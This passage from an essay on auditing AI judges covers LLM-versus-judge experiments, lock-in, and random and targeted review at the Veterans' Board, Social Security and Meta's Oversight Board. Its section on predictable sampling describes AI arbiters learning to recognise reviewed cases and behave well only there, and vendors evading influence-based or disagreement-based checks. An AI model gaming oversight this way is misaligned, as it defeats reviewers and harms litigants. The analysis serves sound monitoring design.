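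### When persuasion stops tracking correctness

Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation, because they have spent decades listening to people whose job is to persuade them. He thinks it would make no sense to call a machine a bad judge if its opinions keep convincing us.

The machine could plausibly have convinced the same people of the opposite. Volokh's design makes this easy to check, because the program drafts an opinion for each outcome anyway. The organisers could give half the panel the opinion for the builder and the other half the opinion for the owner. If both halves were convinced, that would show that the program writes well, but it would be no evidence that the program had picked the right side. Good human advocates can also persuade people of either side, which is one reason courts hear both parties. The organisers could also have a second AI attack each opinion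 before the panel votes, a method researchers call debate.

Competition between vendors would make the problem worse. The program most likely to win a persuasion test may reason well about law, or it may have learned what retired judges tend to overlook, such as a missing line of cases. Volokh worries that litigants will run a public judging program on thousands of versions of their case until they find wording that wins. A vendor could repeatedly test its program on a simulated panel in the same way.

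Machines may already be persuasive enough for this to matter. Posner and Saran cite work by Nyarko and colleagues, in which law professors preferred a language model's answers to students' contract law questions over answers from other professors. Volokh also foresees a shortage of evaluators if programs displace most lawyers and judges, because few people will have the experience the test relies on. He still expects some scholars and activists to keep up their knowledge of the law.

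### Experiments with a known answer

Organisers could instead test machines on cases whose correct answers they have settled in advance. Posner and Saran took this approach in their two experiments, in which language models followed the law more closely than federal judges did.

The legal question in the war-crimes appeal was whether helping an army that commits crimes is a crime only if the help was "specifically directed" at those crimes. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the original study, gave each of the 31 judges one of two real precedents, which answered the question in opposite ways, and described the defendant as either remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal. They later gave the same task to 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations, or 100 times in all. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words long, more than the model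 could take in at once, so the model worked from summaries it had written.

The largest difference between GPT-4o and the judges appeared when the precedent supported the conviction of a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. But when the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time, according to the study's regression estimates. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased towards affirming, because appeal courts affirm most of the decisions they review. Such a bias would be a serious defect in an AI that reviews other AIs' rulings.

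The model's written reasons looked better than the judges'. They mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of runs, against 61 per cent for the judges, and they always matched the verdict, whereas three judges gave reasons that contradicted their own votes. But when Posner and Saran asked the model to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, rather than to decide the appeal as a judge, the description of the defendant did affect its answers, and its reasons never mentioned this. The judges' reasons did not mention sympathy either.

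The second experiment used a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had written for 61 federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. In half of the versions, the case is heard in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. In the other half, it is heard in South Dakota, whose looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions.

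GPT-5's perfect score came from 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges, who were right 52 per cent of the time, had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, because it tells judges to weigh several connections and allows exceptions. A judge who chose the law of the place of the accident may have been using discretion the standard gives judges.

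The Wyoming versions are a fairer test because the rule there is clear. In two of the four, every judge got the answer right, as did GPT-5. GPT-5's lead was statistically significant in only one version, in which the rule would have cut a sympathetic plaintiff's damages to a third. These comparisons are rough, since each version had fewer than eight judges on average. They suggest that the reported gap of 48 percentage points overstates how much better GPT-5 is at applying clear rules, though it made no mistakes and the judges made some.

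### Repeating the experiments on other models

Posner and Saran first circulated the war-crimes study in January 2025, and newer models soon overtook GPT-4o. For the versions published in 2026 they repeated both experiments on other systems. In the war-crimes case, 12 of 14 reruns came out closer to the law students than to the judges. In the car-accident case the results varied widely:

| Model | Legally correct decisions |
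|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |

The best recent models apply this kind of law very reliably, but the reruns show that a certificate would have to be narrow. In the war-crimes case, GPT-4.1 tended to rule against the precedent at one randomness setting and to follow it at a slightly higher one. When Posner and Saran later repeated their GPT-4o runs with the same settings and random seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. An authority would therefore have to approve an exact version with exact settings, test each case many times, and test again whenever the vendor changed anything.

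### Why a perfect score may not make a better judge

Posner and Saran do not conclude that the machine is the better judge. Their main reason is that it decided the war-crimes case much as law students did, and few people think students judge better than experienced professionals. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

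This argument is weaker than it appears, because the comparison with students counts against the machine only if departing from precedent is part of what makes judges good. Students may be worse than judges at managing a trial or spotting a dishonest witness and still be better at following precedent. Some of the judges' departures are also hard to defend as good judging. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured conviction, which looks more like noise in a small sample than wisdom.

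Their other reason is more persuasive. There is no agreed standard for deciding whether the model or the judges reached better results, because lawyers have argued for a century about whether judges should depart from a rule that works badly. Anyone who thinks judges never should will conclude from the experiments that the model did better. Posner and Saran see some value in such departures and tried to get GPT-4o to decide more flexibly. When they told it to take a "legal realist" approach, it reached the same result and added policy arguments for the existing rule.

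Posner and Saran suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes that call for mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. They would keep people in ultimate control because the consensus behind a rule may not last. Volokh would treat a good enough test result as grounds for ending routine review, but Posner and Saran would still have a reason to continue it after a perfect score.

### A rule that did not last

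The Kansas damages cap shows why. In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, run in 2017 and 2018, judges applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, though the experimenters read the law as requiring it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suspect that many of the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down, holding that it violated the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected caps of this kind.

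Under the experiment's scoring, a judge made an error by avoiding the cap where the law required it. That is reasonable, since a trial judge in Wyoming has no authority to abolish a Kansas statute by misapplying the rule on which state's law governs. But the judges were reluctant to apply the cap, and Kansas law soon moved in the same direction, while GPT-5 showed no such reluctance.

GPT-5 was asked only whether the cap applied, not whether it should survive, so its answer doesn't show that it would have kept the cap if it had been sitting as the Kansas Supreme Court. A model that is excellent at applying rules might be excellent or poor at noticing when a rule should be abandoned. A test on settled law can't show which, because its answer key is based on the existing rules.

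Testing the second ability is much harder. The organisers could use old cases in which a court abandoned a precedent, but the models have probably read about the famous ones. Invented cases would have no correct answer to compare with, so the organisers would again have to ask whether the opinion persuades a panel. For law-making, then, an authority would have to rely on Volokh's test where he admits that evaluators are least reliable.

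### One program in every courtroom

Even a well-tested program will have some flaws, and certification could cause those flaws to affect a great many cases. Volokh recognises that if one program seems much better than the others, versions of it might handle all the cases in a jurisdiction. A hacker would then gain far more from breaking into it than from bribing a single judge. An accidental flaw could be just as damaging, for instance if certain irrelevant words in a filing made the program more likely to rule for the person who used them.

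GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent in the car-accident case, but it wasn't guessing at random, since it was correct in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. It seems to have applied the law of the state where both people lived, regardless of the local rule. If GPT-4.1 heard all of Wyoming's cases, no other judge's rulings would conflict with its own and expose the mistake. An authority that happened to test it only on South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score.

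Volokh's example uses ten cases, and a test that small can miss rare flaws, as can Arbitrus's 100 invented disputes. If a flaw affects one case in 100, ten randomly chosen cases have only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected one, and the evaluators would still have to notice the mistake.

Volokh's answer is to have several programs from different vendors vote. The vote would replace a jury on questions of fact and require unanimity or a large majority. Engineers use the same method where a fault in a single design would be too dangerous. Governments could use grants or competition law to help keep rival designs available, which would also ensure a replacement if one program turned out to be easy to hack.

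The benefit depends on the programs making different mistakes. Suppose three programs each choose the wrong one of two outcomes in 5 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong in only about 0.7 per cent of cases. If they all learned the same mistakes from the same texts, the majority will still be wrong in 5 per cent. Posner and Saran's results include examples of both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 would have disagreed in every Wyoming case, so putting them on the same panel would have exposed the problem immediately. But GPT-4o and both Llama models all tended to avoid the damages cap, as the human judges had, even though GPT and Llama come from different companies.

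Voting may be most useful for finding cases for people to review. A human council could read only the rulings on which the programs split, though it would still miss the mistakes that all the programs share. On questions of law, the programs would also have to agree on their reasons, since a majority vote for the builder does not by itself give later arbiters a rule to follow.

### Law that stops changing

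A program can also do harm by staying the same while society changes. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that turning legal rules and procedures into software gives them a new kind of permanence. She writes mainly about human judges working with AI, but she thinks the concern applies at least equally to machines that decide alone.

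Human judges change with their society as they have new experiences and as younger people replace those who retire. A program that learned from past decisions does not adapt unless someone retrains it, and Crootof expects bureaucratic inertia and lobbying to make that difficult. Software is also less visible than a statute, and people who use a system every day may come to see its limits as natural rather than as choices that someone could change.

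Programmers' original choices can matter a great deal. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. For the same driving record, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. The program a city installed would determine the effective speed limit, even though the statute stayed the same.

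Having a human supervise the machine may not solve this. Crootof points out that such systems usually reserve the human's discretion for exceptional cases. When attitudes change, a rule becomes unfair in ordinary cases, and a supervisor looking for exceptions will let those through.

Crootof wrote before today's language models, which are easier to redirect than the software she had in mind. An operator can change a model's written instructions in an afternoon. But certification would remove much of this flexibility. If every change requires a new and expensive test, a vendor has good reason to leave an approved program alone, and the authority that approved it may be reluctant to reconsider.

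She would require regular retraining, with a budget for it and a date by which the system must be replaced. Volokh similarly suggests replacing AI judges every three years and repeating the blind test on the systems then available. He would give the evaluators staggered 18-year terms so that the law doesn't swing with each election.

Regular replacement would keep the law from freezing, but it could make change abrupt. Most of the bench stays when a human judge retires, whereas a single program might hear every dispute about low airspace. If an authority replaced that program, the fly-beneath rule might disappear overnight, with no ruling from which drone operators or the people under the flight paths could learn that the law had changed. The authority could reduce this risk by running the old and new programs on the same past disputes and publishing the cases in which they differ before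 switching.

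## The US Board of Veterans' Appeals: checking a random sample of rulings

Comparing an old and a new program on past disputes shows how they differ only on the cases someone thought to include, not on disputes that haven't happened yet, so an authority would also have to check rulings after they come out. Auditing a random sample takes much less work than reading every ruling, and it can include rulings that nobody appealed, such as the one that sent drones past C's bedroom window.

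The best evidence on random audits comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where the judges are human. For well over a decade, the Board had staff lawyers review a random sample of its judges' drafts, and reported that more than 90% had no errors. Researchers later found that the reviews had made no noticeable difference.

### Drafts drawn by lot

The Board decides veterans' appeals against the Department of Veterans Affairs' decisions on their benefits, mostly for disabilities. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), about 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year, and a disputed claim took seven years on average. A veteran who loses at the Board can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, an independent court that often remands cases to the Board.

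The Board set up its quality review in 1998. A team of staff lawyers checked draft decisions picked at random. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran saw it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

Because chance determined which drafts the lawyers saw, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. This created a natural experiment, with cases already randomly assigned as a researcher would have arranged. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used it to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the team reviewed 5–10 per cent of drafts. David Ames, a co-author, had headed the review office and had come to suspect that its work wasn't helping veterans.

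Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by Ho and David Marcus for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that even when the reviewers declared a decision free of error, the veteran was about as likely to appeal as if nobody had reviewed it. When veterans appealed these decisions, the court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of them. The Board, meanwhile, reported an accuracy rate of 91–95 per cent to Congress and the public, and 94 per cent for 2018.

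The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different cases. The accuracy rate covers a random sample of all drafts, while the court reviews only the decisions that veterans chose to appeal, which are presumably weaker on average. But SIEPR also reports that, on the same decisions, the Board's reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. The selection of cases for appeal can't explain that gap.

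The study also found that cases nobody appealed had about the same error rate as cases in general. This counts against Shavell's economic argument for appeals, which relies on losing parties to reveal mistakes. Many veterans have no lawyer and some die while they wait, which may help explain why some errors are never appealed.

### Why the reviewers found so little

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. A federal law of 1993 requires agencies to set performance measures, and the Board used its accuracy rate as one. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the rate, so the Board had a reason to want few errors recorded. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to "mollify external oversight bodies", especially Congress.

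The lenient standard came from advice by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2002 GAO told the Board to count only errors that would probably lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. This was reasonable, since a misspelt name should not lower an accuracy rate. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* records that the Board had made the change by 2004. The reviewers were now supposed to predict what the court would do, but they passed many decisions that the court then sent back.

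This also explains much of the null result. An accuracy rate of 91–95 per cent means the reviewers flagged only 5–9 drafts in every 100. Even if the judges had corrected all of those, the other drafts would have gone out unchanged, and the court would have kept finding fault with them. The study is therefore strong evidence against lenient review, but it is little guide to what a demanding reviewer could achieve with the same sample.

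Comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases could also have missed one benefit. Judges who knew that any draft could be reviewed might have taken more care over all of them, which would have improved both groups equally. But any such effect was probably small, since the court sent back so many decisions. The judges also had little time for extra care, as each had to decide 25–30 cases a week and a typical file ran to thousands of pages.

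### What the Board has changed

The reviews continue, and GAO examined them again in 2023. GAO director Elizabeth Curda told Congress that the lawyers now sampled about 300 drafts a month and looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable" (Curda 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). They could report an error to the judge only if most of the team and its chief agreed it was one, and the judge was free to ignore them. The Board didn't track whether judges made the corrections.

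In the 2022 fiscal year, the lawyers checked 1,779 drafts under the Board's newer appeals procedure and found errors in 144, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. GAO calculated that the court remanded, at least in part, more than 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022. GAO couldn't verify the accuracy rates for two of those four years because the Board had lost the data.

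Board officials replied that most remands happen because the court finds the Board's explanation "inadequate", and that this term is vague enough for the court to use freely. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand were of this kind, so the remand rate overstates how many veterans the Board wrongly refused. An AI adjudicator can produce as many reasons as anyone asks for, so it would probably get fewer remands than the Board's judges even if it wrongly refused veterans just as often.

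The Board later renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate." Since December 2024, it has also required judges to say within 10 days whether they will correct an error. Officials report a high rate of compliance, according to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), but that rate is based on what judges say they have done or will do. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, *H.R. 6698* (2025), would require the Board to explain the causes of remands in its annual report.

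The Board rejected GAO's fourth recommendation, to study how consistently its judges decide cases. It argued that judges should be independent and that cases differ. GAO answered that it wanted to find common misunderstandings, not to force judges to agree. This recommendation is GAO's most important one for precedent, because a reviewer who looks for undebatable errors in one draft at a time won't find an unwritten rule. The fly-beneath rule would pass such a review, since a sensible person could defend it.

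### How Social Security finds the rule behind the errors

The US Social Security Administration has done more to compare its judges' decisions. Its roughly 1,500 judges completed more than 750,000 disability cases in 2018, and its internal appeal body, the Appeals Council, reviews samples of their decisions. By the early 2000s the agency had found that judges learned little from having cases sent back one at a time, since the reasons for remand stayed much the same from year to year (Ho, Marcus and Ray, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, 2021).

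The Council's staff made a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision and assigned codes to 156 specific errors. Reviewers all recorded errors in the same way, so the agency could see which errors were common in which offices. If a judge's cases showed an unusual pattern, a team could read a batch of that judge's decisions together, which the agency calls a focused review.

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that occasionally gave the wrong answer. When many judges made the same mistake, the cause was sometimes an unclear policy, which the agency rewrote. A memorandum from the Veterans' Board concerned a single draft, whereas a clearer policy improves every later decision that depends on it.

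Social Security also uses software called Insight to check draft decisions for about 30 kinds of possible error. Staff at the appeals level have had it since late 2017 and those at the hearings level since late 2018. It can detect when a draft cites a regulation that doesn't exist, or finds a claimant fit for a job after describing a disability that rules the job out. It only flags problems for a person to consider. A similar check would have caught the invented authorities in the Quebec arbitration.

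Insight reads the draft and some basic data about the claimant, but not the medical records, so it can't detect when a coherent decision misdescribes the evidence. Most of its flags also rely on techniques older than today's language models. In the agency's own studies, Insight was associated with better and faster work, but there has been little formal evaluation. In The Regulatory Review, Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest that AI tools could let an agency check all its decisions continuously, whereas staff could read only a small sample.

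### How much harm a bad rule does before someone catches it

Neither agency's judges make binding precedent, but people could use the same kind of sampling to check arbiters that do. Suppose machine arbiters issue N rulings a day and people review a random C of them. A share p of all rulings applies a particular bad rule, and a reviewer who reads one of these has a chance d of recognising the problem.

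On an average day, the reviewers draw pC rulings that apply the rule and catch pCd of them, so the expected wait for the first catch is 1/(pCd) days. The arbiters issue pN wrong rulings a day in the meantime, so the expected number of wrong rulings by the first catch is pN/(pCd) = N/(Cd).

If the arbiters issue a million rulings a day, a wrong rule affects one ruling in 1,000, and reviewers check 1,000 rulings a day with a 50 per cent chance of recognising the error in each affected ruling, they will take two days on average to find it. By then the arbiters will have issued 2,000 wrong rulings. If each review takes an hour, this requires about 230 full-time reviewers. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these numbers.

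| Situation | Expected wait | Wrong rulings by first catch |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1,000,000, C = 1,000, d = 0.5, p = 0.001 | 2 days | 2,000 |
| Ten times as many rulings | 2 days | 20,000 |
| Reviewers recognise one in six (d = 0.17) | 6 days | 6,000 |
| Reviewers recognise one in 20 (d = 0.05) | 20 days | 20,000 |
| A rule 100 times rarer (p = 0.00001) | 200 days | 2,000 |

The second row shows the main difficulty with a fixed staff of reviewers. If the number of rulings grows tenfold and the rule appears in the same share of them, the reviewers catch it just as quickly, but ten times as many people have lost by then. A council that reported only its average time to detection would miss this increase. To keep the harm constant, it would have to add reviewers in proportion to the arbiters' caseload.

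The third row uses the Veterans' Board as a rough guide to d. Its reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate, so if the court was right each time, they recognised about one problem in six. They may have missed the rest because of the incentive to be lenient, in which case better incentives would help. But d may also fall because the AI adjudicators' reasoning becomes too hard for people to follow, and then hiring more reviewers of the same ability is expensive. At d = 0.05, the council would need ten times as many reviewers to bring the number of wrong rulings back down to 2,000.

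In the last row, p has no effect on the expected harm, because a rarer rule takes longer to catch but does less damage each day. This holds only if the rule stays in use long enough for someone to catch it. If arbiters apply a rule just ten times, reviewers have about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching it. A set of 1,000 such rules would produce 10,000 wrong rulings, and reviewers would catch about five of the rules.

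### When the average is misleading

The formulas give averages, and individual rules can go undetected for much longer. In the first example, the rule has about a 5 per cent chance of still being undetected after six days and 6,000 wrong rulings.

The formulas also hold only if each review is an independent chance to notice the problem, but reviewers may all miss it for the same reason. Suppose that half of all bad rules look wrong to any competent reviewer and the other half look right to all of them. The average d is still 0.5, but reviewers will catch the first kind after about one day and never catch the second, however many rulings they read. The fly-beneath rule could easily be of the second kind, because C's bedroom window doesn't appear in the file.

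The same problem affects software that checks every ruling. A program like Insight looks for particular kinds of error, so if none of its checks covers the bad rule, it will probably miss the rule in every ruling. If a program instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of spotting the rule in each of the million rulings, the arbiters would issue only about 100 wrong rulings before the program first caught the rule, far fewer than with the human reviewers.

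Catching a bad rule helps only if the council then corrects it. If the council takes 30 days to hear argument and overrule the precedent, the arbiters will issue another 30,000 wrong rulings in the meantime, 15 times as many as before the catch. The council could reduce that number by suspending the rule while it decides, but a false alarm would then hurt people who had relied on a good rule. People who have already lost get nothing from the correction unless someone reopens their cases.

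### Choosing rulings by influence or disagreement

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, but reviewers spend much of their time checking the same rules repeatedly. If one rule governs a tenth of all rulings, about 100 of each day's 1,000 reviews will be of rulings that apply it. Reviewers could instead sample by influence, giving priority to rulings that many later rulings follow. They would read the original ruling once and ask whether its rule is a good one.

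If the million daily rulings rely on 20,000 precedents, the council could read them all in 20 days at 1,000 a day, starting with those followed most often. Choosing precedents by how often they are followed is more systematic than picking cases for their importance, as Meta's Oversight Board does, because a rule about drone heights can influence many rulings without looking important.

The Veterans' Board once did something similar after it noticed that the court sent back a very high share of the decisions that cited one precedent, about disabilities that the standard rating schedule doesn't fit. It studied these decisions and trained its judges to handle the precedent. The Board was looking for a precedent that its judges misapplied, but a council could use the same method to look for one that has bad results even when applied faithfully.

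Choosing rulings by their influence has two drawbacks. A ruling becomes influential only after others have followed it, so the council would do better to watch for rulings whose use is growing quickly. De facto precedent also has no citations to count, so the council would need software that groups similar rulings, much as Social Security's staff once used a clustering program to sort pending cases into batches with similar features. The council would still miss most rules that arbiters use only ten times, which is acceptable if people lose parking spaces as a result, but not if they lose their homes.

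The council could also look at cases where different models disagree. In Social Security cases, one judge granted 89 per cent of claims, while another in the same office, with the same population of claimants, granted 19 per cent. In their 2021 report, Ho and colleagues say that such gaps may justify a closer look, though they don't prove poor work. If a single model decides every case, the council would have to run a second one on the same disputes.

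Suppose the two models disagree on 1 per cent of the million rulings, and that these disagreements include half of the rulings that apply the bad rule. If the council draws all its 1,000 reviews from the disagreements, it will catch the rule in about an hour, after some 40 wrong rulings. But it would never catch mistakes that the models share, so it would be sensible to keep 200 of the reviews for a purely random sample. The expected wait to catch a shared mistake would still be long, at 10 days and 10,000 wrong rulings.

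### When the sample is predictable

Adjudicators who can guess which cases will be reviewed may take care over those and neglect the rest. Ho and colleagues warn of this in their 2021 report, and add that such sampling could improve decisions in one area while worsening them in another. A machine arbiter could do the same if its training rewarded it for passing reviews and it learned to recognise the cases that reviewers tend to choose.

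Sampling by influence would be easy to evade. A vendor could protect a rule by having its arbiter issue 50 similar rulings and spread later citations among them, so that none looked influential. Sampling by disagreement would reward a vendor for training its arbiter to agree with the model the council uses as a check. This would make the arbiter look better while removing the disagreements that reviewers rely on.

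The people who choose the sample can abuse it too. In the early 1980s, Social Security's Bellmon Review initially targeted judges who granted benefits especially often. Lawsuits and political opposition to the programme ended it. Judges who know that only their grants will be reviewed have a reason to refuse more claims. An AI arbiter's operator could create the same pressure by reviewing only the rulings that cost it money.

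A council could prevent most of this by drawing the sample only after the rulings are final. It could keep the exact selection method secret at first, then publish it with the results so that outsiders could check the draw. Part of the sample should always be random, since no vendor can arrange for its rulings to avoid random selection.

### Courts that defer to an audit

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, legal scholar Caputo (2026) proposes making audits the basis of judicial review. Caputo starts from the problem that government agencies need expertise to handle complex matters, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts and the public to oversee. US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, which could make oversight even harder. Caputo thinks AI could also help by making technical decisions easier for outsiders to examine.

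Under the proposal, an agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A court reviewing the agency's decisions would check whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. If it had, the court would defer to the agency on that basis rather than because of its expertise. If an update was so large that it in effect amended the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. The agency therefore could not suddenly drop the fly-beneath rule just by installing a new model.

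The proposal's main attraction is its cost. An agency can often reuse one audit for many decisions, so Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Judging a whole system this way also has some legal support. Under the US Supreme Court's test for fair procedure, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts consider the risk that a procedure will produce wrong decisions. Ho and colleagues read the test as protecting the accuracy of the system as a whole. Marcus and Engstrom (2026) similarly argue that due process must cover how courts design their institutions to decide many cases fairly and accurately.

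The Veterans' Board shows how deferring to an audit could go wrong. Its audit had a random sample, skilled reviewers and a published accuracy rate above 90 per cent. A court that deferred to it would still have approved decisions that the existing court sent back. Deference would also make the score matter more, because a good one would then protect the agency from judges as well as from Congress. Outsiders discovered the problem only with internal records and the help of the programme's former head.

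An independent auditor would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The agency could also publish the reviewed decisions with names removed, as the 2021 report recommends, so that researchers could check the auditor's work. The auditor's staff could take a test with planted errors to give the court an estimate of d. Without that estimate, the court could learn very little from an accuracy rate.

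Even an honest audit could overlook a bad precedent. A rule that affects one ruling in 1,000 would appear fewer than twice, on average, in a sample the size of the Board's, which had 1,779 drafts. If the auditor caught every instance and there were no other errors, the system would still score 99.9 per cent. A court would then tell the people wronged by the rule that the system is very accurate.

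An audit also needs an agreed answer to measure against, and a question of new law doesn't have one. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. It would be odd for courts to refuse this deference to human experts and then grant it to a machine that had passed an audit.

A court could instead rely on audits only for the millions of rulings that apply existing rules, and review the most followed precedents itself, without deference. Judges would then focus on the rulings where one reversal does the most good, though they would still have to understand the precedents. Caputo suggests, more speculatively, that advances in AI research may eventually let overseers verify the substance of an agency's reasoning, which would make the precedents easier to understand.

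The rule about updates would also need to change. It applies when an agency alters its model, but arbiters that follow one another's rulings can change the law every day while the model stays the same. For precedent, the trigger would have to depend on the rulings too. For example, the operator might need a fresh review of any new ruling once later arbiters had followed it 1,000 times.

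## Meta's Oversight Board: choosing a few cases to set rules for millions

A higher body can also decide what people should read by picking the cases it considers most important, rather than by counting how often arbiters follow a ruling. The Oversight Board does this kind of selective review for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The board began work in 2020 and rules on whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Its members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures, according to an AFP report in Dawn.

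The Board had 21 members at the end of 2025, and software makes many of the decisions they oversee. In January 2025 Meta said it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That would be at least 200,000 mistakes a day.

### From a removed post to a panel of five

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), both the person who posted an item and anyone who reported it to Meta can appeal. This is a wider group than most courts allow, though it excludes people who were harmed by a post but never reported it. Appellants must first exhaust Meta's own appeals, and then have 15 days to appeal to the Board. They also need an active Facebook or Instagram account, which is a problem for anyone whose only account Meta has disabled. The Board cannot review private messages or anything Meta treated as spam.

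Meta can refer cases too, if it considers them significant and difficult. A committee of at least three Board members chooses which cases to hear by majority vote. Under its charter, the Board should prefer cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions, as Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Special Collection of the Case Law on Freedom of Expression* (2022) notes. Because the Board selects cases for their value in setting rules, a plain mistake that raises no new issue is unlikely to be heard.

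A panel of five Board members reviews each standard case, and at least one of them comes from the region the post mainly affects. They read the user's statement, Meta's history of the case and Meta's explanation of its decision, and they can consult outside experts. They can also ask Meta for similar posts, but Meta may decline if it thinks the panel doesn't reasonably need them or if supplying them isn't technically feasible. The Board therefore needs Meta's help to look for de facto precedent. The bylaws also don't require the case file to show which software removed a post or how often that software is wrong.

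The whole Board reviews the panel's draft and can send the case to a new panel. What Meta must do next depends on which part of the decision is at issue:

| Part of the decision | Meta's duty |
|---|---|
| Ruling on the post | Carry it out within seven days, unless that could break the law |
| Identical posts in a parallel context | Look for them, and act if Meta decides it has the technical and operational capacity |
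| Recommendations and policy advisory opinions | Reply publicly within 60 days, with no duty to comply |

### Precedent for the Board, advice for Meta

The charter gives the Board's earlier decisions "precedential value" and describes them as "highly persuasive" where the facts or policies are substantially similar, as quoted by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law. This rule guides later panels of the Board but doesn't oblige Meta's moderators or models to follow the Board's reasoning. Under the bylaws, Meta commits only to being "informed by" rulings when it refines policy in similar contexts.

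Only the duty about identical content directly affects other users. In *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021), Facebook, as Meta was then called, explained that it acts first on the post itself, then on identical content with parallel context. Software can easily find a copied image, but judging whether the context is parallel is harder, because someone may share the same picture to condemn it or to celebrate it.

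Meta's software can also spread a bad decision, as the Board found in *Colombian Police Cartoon* (2022). Meta had wrongly added a cartoon of police beating someone to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed matching posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 per cent won, but each successful appeal restored only one post. The cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board, so the mistaken entry kept working as a binding precedent despite those reversals.

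### One decision for every 8,000 appeals

In 2023 users sent the Board about 400,000 appeals. It decided a little over 50 cases that year, or about one for every 8,000 appeals, and overturned Meta's original decision in around 90 per cent of those cases. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists 2026 cases numbered up to at least 40, so the Board still decides only a tiny share of the cases it could review.

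The Board picks its cases, so the 90 per cent is not an error rate. Many cases end in a "summary decision", which the Board issues when Meta reverses its decision after the Board has shown interest in the case. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't choose cases for their importance, so its figures are a better rough guide. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes with platforms in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. These disputes came from users who chose to complain, so the rate for all platform decisions is presumably much lower.

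The Board's advice has a wider reach than its rulings. The Oversight Board's annual report for 2024 counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and puts 74 per cent of them in a single category covering changes Meta has made, changes in progress, and work Meta says it already does. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) gives a later figure of 75 per cent and describes all of these recommendations as implemented, which is probably too generous. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Some of them overlap, and Meta tracks one set of similar recommendations from three separate cases as a single piece of work.

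### Language models take over the first decision

Meta has long combined automated systems with human reviewers. In January 2025 it said it would use automatic removal mainly for serious violations and wait for users to report lesser ones. Meta was testing more advanced AI that year, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the start of that AI's deployment.

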